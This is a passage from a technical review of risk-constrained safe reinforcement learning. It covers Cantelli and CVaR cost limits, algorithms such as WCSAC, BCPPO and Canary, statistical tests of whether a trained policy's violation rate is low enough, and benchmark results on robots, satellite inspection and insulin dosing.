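
CVaR(C) ≤ E[C] + σ · √((1 − α)/α)

With k = √((1 − α)/α), every policy that meets the limit therefore has a CVaR of at most d, whatever the shape of its cost distribution. The VaR is never higher than the CVaR, so at most a share α of its episodes cost more than d. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives the same result for the VaR. For any t > 0,

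P(C ≥ E[C] + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

and the right-hand side equals α when t = kσ.

A smaller k would not always work, because some policies reach the bound exactly. These policies have only two possible costs, and the higher one has probability α. The Cantelli limit therefore limits the worst CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation could have. If the designer assumes a normal distribution, k can be much smaller.

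| k for | α = 0.1 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution (Cantelli) | 3 | 7 | 9.95 |
| CVaR of a normal distribution | 1.755 | 2.421 | 2.665 |
| VaR of a normal distribution | 1.28 | 2.05 | 2.33 |

The next table compares the true CVaR of policies A to E with the values that the Cantelli and normal formulas give for it.

| Policy | True, α = 0.1 | Cantelli | Normal | True, α = 0.01 | Cantelli | Normal |
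|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 308 | 90 |
| B | 37 | 100 | 62 | 307 | 307 | 90 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 28 | 20 | 109 | 37 |
| D | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Policy A reaches the Cantelli bound at α = 0.1, and policy B reaches it at α = 0.01. The normal formula again gives values that are much too low for both, so using it with a budget of 100 at α = 0.01 would mean accepting B.

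The Cantelli limit is conservative. With a budget of 25 at α = 0.1, it rejects C, whose cost never exceeds 20, because the formula does not use the highest possible cost. The normal formula also rejects C, but only narrowly. For a policy with a mean cost of 10, this budget allows a standard deviation of at most 5 under the Cantelli limit and about 8.5 under the normal one. At α = 0.01, these maximums fall to 1.5 and 5.6.

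Unlike a variance cap, the combined limit rejects E, because it includes the mean. But it can still penalise good episodes. The earlier robot has a cost of 20 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean plus three standard deviations is 25.8. This exceeds the budget of 25, although the robot would pass if its cost were always 20.

### Methods that assume normal costs

To train with such a limit, an algorithm needs the sum of the mean's gradient and k/(2σ) times the variance's gradient. Most published methods choose k by assuming a normal distribution.

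An early example, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), applied the assumption to the return. Its critic uses a normal distribution for each state-action pair, so a simple formula gives the CVaR. Speed matters because every update needs the CVaR for every sampled step. The algorithm also draws a new α for each episode so that one policy can learn to act at any level of caution. The paper defends the normal curve's light tail on the grounds that the penalty for a collision is bounded. This defence is weak because B's cost is also bounded, and the normal formula still misses its CVaR by more than 200. The paper also notes that each curve describes only one state-action pair, so the distribution over whole episodes can be more complicated. This helps only once the robot's state shows that a disaster is likely.

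Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues published in 2021, calculates the CVaR of the cost with the formula for a normal distribution. It builds on soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and enforces the CVaR limit with a multiplier. *TRC* uses a trust region instead. It calculates the CVaR from the expected cost and the expected squared cost. To predict the effect of an update, it derives an upper bound on the new policy's expected squared cost and combines this with an existing bound on the mean. In practice, it drops the terms that measure the distance between the old and new policies because it assumes these terms are small, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

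*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that both methods had fewer violations than methods with an expected-cost limit. It favors such critics over CVaR estimates from sampled episodes, on the grounds that the error of those estimates can grow when the state has many dimensions. This reason seems doubtful for the CVaR of a whole episode, because its sampling error depends directly on the episodes in the tail.

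*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) calls the limit a mean-std constraint. At α = 1, its k is zero, so the constraint limits only the mean. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from a distributional critic, although such a critic could also estimate the CVaR directly. The critic learns from targets that combine observed costs over several steps with its own predictions of later costs. Using observed costs from more steps reduces the bias but adds noise.

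Their method also handles several constraints at once. If no policy in the trust region meets them all, it looks for a small step that reduces every violated cost measure. Kim and colleagues prove that this reaches a safe policy in finitely many updates if the constraints are convex, but with neural network policies they aren't generally convex. In walking tasks with several constraints, the method met them all in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method. In Safety Gym tasks, it had 1.78 times fewer violations. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't test whether the normal formula gives the right CVaR.

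Other methods avoid the assumption. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) predicts quantiles of the cost to deal with heavy tails, and adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of observed episode costs. It had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

### Disagreement between critics

A method from August 2026 looks like another normal-model limit but measures something else. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, borrow a formula that Louis Bachelier derived in 1900 to price options. If X has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, its expected excess over a level K is

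E[max(X − K, 0)] = (μ − K) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (μ − K)/s

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ is the height of its bell curve at z. The CVaR formula contains the same kind of expected excess. In BCPPO, however, X is not the cost of an episode. It is the *average* future cost that one of five critics predicts for a given state and action. The critics start from different random parameters and train on different random selections of the data, so s measures how much they disagree.

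The method sets K at μ plus 1.795s, so the mean cancels and the formula reduces to 0.0145 times s. The penalty therefore reflects uncertainty about the cost rather than the cost's randomness. If all five critics correctly predicted B's mean cost of 10, the penalty would be zero, although B would still have a disaster in 1 per cent of episodes. When Hou and colleagues removed part of the training data and retrained the critics, their disagreement helped to identify the missing region. The paper says explicitly that this disagreement is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

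The multiplier for the mean cost also multiplies this penalty, so the penalty has no effect when the multiplier is zero. On the Ant task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1 per cent of the logged updates, so disagreement can hardly explain the results there.

The experiments included a reproduction of WCSAC and used an artificial cost, with a small penalty for large actions and a spike when observation values were large. The table gives the return and the CVaR of the cost per step at α = 0.05, averaged over five training runs.

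| Task (return / CVaR) | BCPPO | WCSAC | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 17.37 / 0.173 | −0.01 / 0.006 | 18.75 / 2.013 |
| Button | 15.28 / 0.254 | −4.80 / 1.384 | 14.75 / 1.353 |
| Push | 0.72 / 0.198 | −2.25 / 1.078 | 0.41 / 1.332 |
| Hopper | 773 / 0.013 | 3,129 / 0.016 | 3,498 / 0.099 |
| Ant | 1,287 / 0.159 | −195 / 4.443 | 3,943 / 0.540 |

On Hopper, WCSAC earned four times BCPPO's return with almost the same CVaR. On Goal it was safe but achieved nothing, and on Ant it had both the lowest return and the highest CVaR. Hou and colleagues did not tune the methods for each task, so these failures may be weak evidence against the normal model itself. Across all seven methods, 18 of the 175 trained policies met the limit on the mean while their CVaR exceeded it.

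### Enforcing the Cantelli limit

Tangri and Calliess (2026) aim to keep the probability of a cost above a ceiling d to at most α, and they use the larger k that works for every distribution. They published the method early in 2026 as *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* and revised the paper in September as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, renaming the method Canary.

A direct way to do this is to give each episode a cost of 1 if it exceeds the ceiling and 0 otherwise, and then apply an expected-cost limit of α. But an agent that has never exceeded the ceiling gets no signal about how close it came. Canary uses the ordinary costs, so it can learn caution from episodes that stay below the ceiling. Squaring both sides of the Cantelli limit gives its constraint:

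(1/α − 1) · Var(C) − (d − E[C])² ≤ 0

The squared form needs an extra condition, E[C] ≤ d. Without it, policy E would satisfy the constraint with a ceiling of 25, because its variance is zero and the expression equals −225.

The variance requires the expected squared cost, which Canary turns into a sum of charges for single steps. If y is the cost so far in the episode and the next step costs c, the charge is

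c² + 2yc

For three hazard steps that each cost 1, the charges are 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 3² = 9. As with CVaR, the state has to include y. An ordinary critic can then learn the expected squared cost the same way it learns the expected cost. The squared *mean* has no such charge because it depends on pairs of independent episodes. Canary moves the squared mean to the other side of the constraint and approximates it by squaring the new policy's predicted mean.

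The rest of the method follows Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Within the trust region, each update takes the first of these steps that is possible:

1. If some policy is predicted to meet both the Cantelli constraint and the mean limit, choose the one with the highest predicted return.
2. If only the mean limit is within reach, keep to it and reduce the Cantelli expression as far as possible.
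3. If even the mean limit is out of reach, reduce the mean cost as far as possible.

The last two are recovery steps that ignore the reward. The first version of the method used a simpler rule, switching to ordinary CPO on the mean cost whenever the mean reached the ceiling.

CPO bounds the worst constraint violation after a policy update, and Tangri and Calliess extend this bound to the Cantelli constraint. But the extended bound has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, where γ is the discount factor for costs. The revised experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), so the bound is infinite and doesn't limit the violation in those experiments.

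### Results on three tasks

The first version included a frozen lake on which the agent had to keep the cost below 15 in 95 per cent of episodes. Each tile of deep snow cost 2. Each ice tile cost only 0.5 but had a 10 per cent chance of a slip that added 10. Over six tiles, ice would cost 9 on average and snow 12, but two or more slips would push the total on ice above 15 in 11 per cent of crossings. CPO with an expected-cost limit crossed the ice, while the Cantelli method learned to stay on the snow, which cost more on average but was less likely to exceed the limit.

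The revised experiments limit violations to 2 per cent, so k is 7. The tasks are a version of this lake called IcyLake, the navigation task PointGoal, and EcoAnt, in which a four-legged robot must walk without using too much energy. Tangri and Calliess trained each method on each task with 30 random seeds. The main competing method, CVaR-CPO, limits the CVaR with a distributional critic.

On PointGoal, both methods stayed within the 2 per cent limit in 87 per cent of seeds. On the other two tasks, Canary did so in 100 and 87 per cent of seeds, and CVaR-CPO in 0 and 53 per cent. A CVaR below the ceiling guarantees that violations are within the limit, so CVaR-CPO's failures must come from how it estimated or enforced the CVaR, not from the choice of CVaR as the measure.

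Another baseline, CPPO, adds a CVaR penalty to PPO. It was the only method that Tangri and Calliess tuned by search, so tuning did not favour their own method. On EcoAnt, CPPO's best setting still had about twice the permitted violation rate. On IcyLake, all 12 settings in the search had violation rates between 32 and 37 per cent.

Canary's caution cost it some reward. EcoAnt has an energy ceiling of 150, and to keep violations to 2 per cent, the Cantelli limit requires the robot's mean energy use to stay seven standard deviations below that ceiling. If the standard deviation were 10, the mean could be at most 80. If energy use were normally distributed, a mean of about 129 would meet the same 2 per cent target, so the robot could use far more energy for walking.

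On two of the three tasks, the trained policies still violated the Cantelli constraint, so Cantelli's inequality does not explain why so many seeds stayed within 2 per cent on those tasks. Training lowered the mean and variance, and this was enough because the actual tails were lighter than the worst case. This result is useful in practice but weaker than a guarantee that holds for any distribution.

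Replacing the Cantelli formula with the normal one would not have been a reliable fix, because Tangri and Calliess found that actual violation rates differed from those a normal model implies. Such a gap can be large. A normal distribution with policy A's mean and variance would exceed a ceiling of 90 in 0.4 per cent of episodes, but A exceeds it in 10 per cent.

### Is the estimate stable for very strict limits?

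Tangri and Calliess also claim that their estimates stay accurate as α gets smaller, while CVaR estimates become noisier. They count how many of N episodes contribute to each estimate. An estimate of the violation probability uses only the episodes above the ceiling, and a CVaR estimate uses about αN episodes. The Cantelli estimate uses every episode with a non-zero cost. If the share of such episodes is f, the relative variance of the Cantelli estimate and its gradient shrinks as 1/(fN), which does not depend on α.

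This advantage requires frequent costs, such as energy use, which occurs in every episode. If a robot enters a hazard in only 1 per cent of episodes, a Cantelli estimate is based on no more informative episodes than a CVaR estimate at α = 0.01. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge this limitation.

The proof also assumes bounded relative moments, meaning that among episodes with a cost, the average fourth power of the cost is at most K times the square of the average squared cost, with the same K for every α. If energy use is nearly normal, this assumption is mild, and the variance estimate is equally accurate however strict the limit is.

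Policy B has a cost in every episode, so f = 1, the best possible value. But its K must be at least 90, and the estimate of its average squared cost from 100 episodes has a relative error of about 95 per cent. If the disaster were ten times rarer and its cost rose to 951, the variance would stay the same, but K would have to be at least 900 and the error would rise to about 300 per cent. If stricter limits lead to policies with ever rarer and larger disasters, no single K is large enough, and the Cantelli estimate also becomes noisier.

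Suppose the ceiling is 100 and α is 0.02. B exceeds the ceiling in 1 per cent of episodes, so it meets the actual limit, but it violates the Cantelli constraint by a wide margin. The estimated Cantelli expression is about −8,600 in a 100-episode batch without a disaster and about 36,000 in a batch with one. Canary would therefore swing between too little caution and too much, as training did under the variance cap.

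## Testing whether a trained policy is safe

Estimates as noisy as these can't show that the finished policy is safe. It needs its own test:

1. Freeze the policy and run it exactly as it will run in use.
2. Run fresh episodes, with layouts that played no part in training the policy or choosing it. Fix their number in advance.
3. Add up each episode's rewards and costs without discounting.
4. From the same episodes, compute the mean, variance and CVaR of the cost, the violation rate (the share of episodes over the ceiling) and the mean return.
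5. Give an interval for each number, to show how much it could change with other episodes.
6. Repeat the test on policies from other training runs and list each result separately.

Researchers often break the first rule by turning off the policy's randomness and testing only its average action. A robot that meets its budget by choosing at random between a fast and a slow manoeuvre would then do something in between, which it may rarely have tried in training.

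Fresh episodes matter most when the designer picks the best of several policies. Suppose ten training runs all produce policy B, which costs 7 in 99 per cent of episodes and 307 in the rest. If each run gets 100 test episodes, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one run shows no disaster in its tests. The designer would pick the policy from that run, although it is no safer than the others.

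A common method for computing the intervals is the bootstrap, which draws 100 episodes at random with replacement from the 100 observed, recomputes the measure, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95 per cent of the results. The earlier robot had 80 episodes at a cost of 5, 15 at 60 and 5 at 240. Its mean cost is 25, give or take 10, and its variance is 2,815, with a standard error of about 1,000. The violation rate for a ceiling of 25 is 20 per cent, with an interval from 13 to 29, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 150, with an interval from 78 to 240. These 100 episodes are enough to reject the robot for its tail costs, but not to determine whether its mean cost is within a budget of 25.

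The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no disaster. If 100 episodes of policy B all have a cost of 7, every resample contains only 7s, and the interval for the CVaR runs from 7 to 7.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

If each episode independently exceeds the ceiling with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95 per cent confidence:

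p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is roughly the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the exact formula for small medical trials, with patients in place of episodes.

| Clean episodes, no violations | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
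| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's violation rate is below 2 per cent takes 149 episodes with no violations. A test that allows one violation needs 236 episodes, and one that allows two needs 313. The designer has to choose among these before starting. If the designer plans 149 episodes but extends the test to 236 whenever one violation occurs, a policy whose true rate is 2 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

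Policies that meet the limit can also fail the test. A policy with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of completing 149 episodes without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent has an 86 per cent chance. A designer who wants a reasonable chance of passing needs a policy with a violation rate well below the limit, or a longer test that allows some violations.

A test with no recorded violations is also weak evidence of safety if it could have missed harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the 3/n rule for drug trials, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and how long they followed them. For a robot, the cost signal has to register the harm, and the test episodes have to be as long as those in use, because a 2 per cent chance of a violation each day becomes a 13 per cent chance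 over a week if the days are independent.

Guaranteeing a CVaR takes far more episodes, because a single disaster that did not occur in the test can have a very high cost. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that the standard bounds on CVaR need a known range of outcomes. In the hazard task, the highest possible cost is 1,000. The usual construction, which *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) generalises, starts from the observed distribution of costs and makes it more pessimistic by a margin that shrinks as 1/√n. For 100 episodes at 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 12 per cent of episodes, and the bound is calculated as if all of these had the highest possible cost. Since 12 per cent is more than the worst tenth, the upper bound on the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1,000, whatever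 costs were observed in the test.

If every test episode has zero cost, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound. At most a share 3/n of episodes has any cost, and no episode has a cost above 1,000, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 30,000/n. Showing that the CVaR is within a budget of 25 takes about 1,200 episodes without a single hazard step. For tests in which some episodes have a cost, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound whose error depends on α × n. That bound contains the unknown true CVaR, so it is more useful for planning a test than for interpreting its result.

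These tests concern a single policy. To judge whether the same method would produce a safe policy next time, we can apply the same formula to training runs instead of episodes. If three runs out of three are safe, the method could still fail up to 63 per cent of the time. Five safe runs out of five lower this bound to 45 per cent. Tangri and Calliess did 30 runs per task, and on the task where all 30 met the limit, the bound is below 10 per cent. A designer who deploys one tested policy therefore mainly needs enough episodes, but showing that one method is safer than another requires enough training runs.

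### Five algorithms and their worst episodes

Most benchmark results give only the mean cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) also measured the CVaR of the undiscounted cost at α = 0.1 for five algorithms that limit the expected cost. They trained each policy for a million steps with a cost budget of 25, then ran it for 1,000 steps in each of 100 new layouts, using its mean action. SAC-Lag and TRPO-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to SAC and TRPO, and FOCOPS is a simpler relative of CPO. The number after each task name is its difficulty level.

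| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
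| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of them came close to a CVaR of 25, but the paper's title describes only one row, CPO on PointGoal1. Its mean cost was 19, and the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 of that, so the other nine tenths averaged under 6. In the remaining rows, the mean was already about twice the budget or more, so an ordinary benchmark table would have shown the problem.

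The results are also weaker evidence about the algorithms than they appear, because each row rests on one to four training runs and not every algorithm ran on every task. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, PPO-Lag earned twice the return on PointGoal and kept its cost within budget. A million training steps may have been too few here, and using the policy's average action in testing may have changed the cost.

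### Stricter constraints that did not help

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 38 training runs in all.

| Constraint | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gate | A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The policy seeks reward where it predicts none and avoids violations elsewhere. | 13 |
| Budget in the state | The policy sees how much of the budget is left. Once it is overspent, a penalty replaces the reward. | 4 |
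| Tail-driven multiplier | The multiplier follows the CVaR, or the mean plus k standard deviations, of the last ten episodes. | 12 |
| CVaR critic | A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy pays for the highest ones. | 9 |

As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the multiplier and critic methods gave a CVaR between 200 and 420. The multiplier method kept a high return only when the multiplier was near zero, and its mean costs were then far over budget.

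A safe policy does exist, since a robot that stopped outside the hazards would have no return and almost no cost. Training failed to find even this trivial solution. These policies had no return and a CVaR above 130, which is worse than the 110 of plain TRPO-Lag. One reason may be noise in the signal, because with ten episodes and α = 0.1, the tail-driven multiplier follows the cost of only the worst episode. Lee and colleagues' CVaR-limited robot did reach goals at zero cost, though on an easier version of the task with the same starting state in every episode.

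Each of the 38 runs used a different setting and a single random seed. The standard 100-episode test covers only 17 PointGoal1 policies, one of them trained without a constraint, so the evidence for the other runs comes from training logs.

### Why the walking robots were easier

In the walking tasks, each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is still 25. Tetteh and Fleming used these tasks to test their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest quarter of the predicted cost quantiles and explores actions that look promising under optimistic estimates of reward and cost. The table gives the average return and CVaR, mostly over three runs.

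| Task (return / CVaR) | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag | PPO-Lag | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC met the CVaR limit in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. At least one PPO-Lag run on each task exceeded the limit despite seemingly safe averages of 18 and 15, so a test should list the runs separately.

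When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with a penalty on the mean cost, the robots stayed safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246, so the CVaR penalty was not what kept them safe. All the variants kept a fixed multiplier chosen for the task, between 20 and 30, and these high values may be the main reason the robots stayed safe. WCSAC's multiplier was only 5, so its failures on Hopper and Walker2d are weak evidence against it.

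Lowering the ordinary expected-cost budget also worked. SAC-Lag met the CVaR limit on HalfCheetah when it trained with a budget of 10 instead of 25, with a return of 1,693, and on Hopper with a budget of 5 and a return of 1,000. PPO-Lag met the limit on Hopper with a budget of 5, but did not meet it on HalfCheetah with any tested budget. Each result comes from one training run. Lowering the budget can work because costs are never negative, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, and a mean of 2.5 or less always keeps it within 25. Budgets of 5 and 10 do not guarantee this, but they leave much less total cost that could fall in the worst episodes.

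The two authors explain the contrast with navigation by arguing that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policy was within budget every time, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7 per cent of episodes were safe. The explanation fits the tasks, since a walking robot can stay under the speed threshold everywhere by running slightly slower, while a navigating robot needs a different detour on every floor. But all the successes were walking tasks and all the failures were navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be the cause.

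To look within one task, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The robot with two hazards had the most safe episodes, but its CVaR was still 116 because its six violations had an average cost between 177 and 194. Ranking by violation rate alone would have put it first. The multiplier stayed at 0.06 throughout, so the table shows how much safety that value provides on different floors. With a higher multiplier, the robot with a single hazard might well have met the limit.

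### A variance penalty checked against the exact optimum

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) tests a variance penalty on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A spacecraft starts at one of five satellites and has 25 days to inspect as many of the others as it can reach. Each inspection is worth between 1 and 4. At any time, up to two of the remaining satellites are risky, for instance because they tumble. Inspecting a risky one brings an extra 2.5 with probability 0.85 and a loss of 8 otherwise.

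For a satellite worth 2.5, the risky state raises the expected value from 2.5 to 3.05 but adds a variance of about 21.5. Ignoring later inspections, an agent that maximises the mean minus λ times the variance should avoid the risk once λ exceeds 0.026. Abdin's agent applies this rule at each decision, using a critic's 200 predicted quantiles of the remaining return. The results are averages over three training runs, all tested on the same 4,000 campaigns.

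| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Lower decile | Campaigns with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The lower decile is the return that 90 per cent of campaigns exceed. Raising λ to 0.3 halved the variance and cut the loss rate, the share of campaigns with a negative total return, by about 40 per cent, but it also reduced the mean return by a quarter. The most cautious agent collected less than one that picks satellites at random, but its loss rate was far lower. With 4,000 campaigns, the standard error of each loss rate is about half a percentage point, so the improvement is real. The variance penalty worked well here because a negative total can only come from a failed risky inspection, which is also the main source of variance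 within a campaign. A designer who needed a loss rate of 2 per cent would still have to reject all four policies.

Abdin also computed the efficient frontier, the highest mean return possible at each variance, by checking every feasible order of visits (4 to 24 per campaign). The frontier means at the variances of the three trained policies are 9.38, 8.22 and 7.07, and the trained policies achieved 94 to 96 per cent of these. However, their returns had better tails than those of the frontier policies.

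| Policy | Variance | Lower decile | Campaigns with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0.1 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| Frontier | 28.3 | −2.20 | 14.2% |
| Trained, λ = 0.3 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Frontier | 20.5 | −2.49 | 11.6% |

Two policies with the same variance can thus differ by four percentage points in how often they lose. Between the two frontier policies, the lower decile even got worse as the variance fell. The explanation lies in what the variance covers:

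total variance = average variance within a campaign + variance of the expected return between campaigns

Suppose half the campaigns have an expected return of 12 and the other half 4. This difference adds 16 to the total variance. A planner can reduce the total variance by collecting less in the higher-return campaigns, but this prevents no failures. The frontier minimises total variance, which favours such choices. The trained agent accounts only for the variance from the current state onwards, most of which comes from risky inspections. When starting conditions vary a lot, a tester should therefore report the variance within each condition as well as the total.

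### When CVaR stops a robot from learning

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) is relevant to the choice of risk measure, though its experiments include no safety cost. Its agents learn to cross mazes from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The policy proposes several actions, and the agent chooses one by applying a risk measure to the predicted returns. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over five training runs, when only this measure changes.

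| Maze and data | Mean | CVaR | Exponential utility | Mean-variance | Kang and Kwon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, humanoid | 77 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 87 |
| Maze with random teleporters | 38 | 54 | 44 | 46 | 71 |
| Large maze, exploratory data | 84 | 2 | 86 | 85 | 93 |

CVaR beat the mean in the first two mazes and failed almost completely in the third, even though Kang and Kwon picked its best setting for each task. In data from haphazard exploration, almost any action is sometimes followed by failure, so the worst outcomes may look the same for good and bad actions. Mean-variance never did much better than the mean, but its performance never collapsed.

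Their own rule gives more weight to worse outcomes without ignoring the good ones. At its usual setting, it approximates the expected value of the lowest of three independent returns, so it is closely related to the mean minus the Gini deviation. With a much stronger aversion to risk, it also fell to zero on the exploratory data. These results favor applying CVaR to a separate cost and checking the return whenever α is small. The study can't show which measure prevents harm, because success in a maze is not the same as a low cost.

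### Conditions that change after training

Testing on fresh layouts from the same simulator does not show how the policy behaves when the world differs from the simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated diabetes patients. They trained eight algorithms with cost constraints to recommend insulin doses and meals for one patient per group, then tested them on nine others whose bodies responded differently. On the training patients, seven of the eight kept blood glucose in the healthy range for 83 to 89 per cent of the time. On the new patients, this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to below the target of 80 per cent for all seven. The eighth kept glucose in range less than 40 per cent of the time on both the training patients and the new ones.

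Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a designer can reduce the drop by training on many. Kwon and colleagues instead added a filter that forecasts glucose for each candidate action and discourages the dangerous ones. The filter raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14 points in type 2 patients with an insulin pump. In those without a pump, the gain was 4.5 points and glucose levels became more variable, a side effect that measuring only time in range would have missed.

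A similar test for the robot would vary the floor's grip, the number of hazards and the episode length, one at a time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 2 per cent in every one of ten conditions, the robot would need to complete about 263 episodes without a violation in each.

The table lists common test results with their likely causes and what to check next.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next checks |
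|---|---|---|
| Mean cost within budget, CVaR far above it | A few very costly episodes, which an expected-cost constraint permits | Replay the worst episodes and look for a shared cause; train with a CVaR limit or a lower mean budget |
| CVaR changes a lot between test batches | Too few episodes in the tail | Run at least 1,000 episodes at α = 0.1, and more for a smaller α |
| Variance fell, but the worst outcomes did not improve | The penalty removed good outcomes or differences between layouts | Compare the lower decile, and the variance within each layout |
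| Low cost and almost no return | Multiplier too high, or a budget that leaves no room for the task | Compare with a robot that stands still; look at the return of the safe episodes |
| High cost and almost no return | Training failed | Train without the constraint first, then for longer; check the cost critic against real episodes |
| Multiplier keeps rising, policy hardly changes | The worst episodes all cost the same, so the CVaR gradient is zero | Hold the threshold ν at the budget |
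| Cost within budget in training, over it in the test | Discounted costs, averages over older policies, or a switch to average actions | Recompute the undiscounted cost of the final policy, with and without random actions |
| Safe at one checkpoint, unsafe at the next | The multiplier responds late and the cost oscillates | Plot the multiplier against the cost; add a proportional term; retest the chosen checkpoint |
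| Some training runs safe, others not | Unstable training | List every run; deploy only a policy that has passed its own test |
| Safe in the test, unsafe in use | Changed conditions, longer episodes, or harm that the cost signal misses | Vary one condition at a time; test at full length; compare recorded costs with real incidents |
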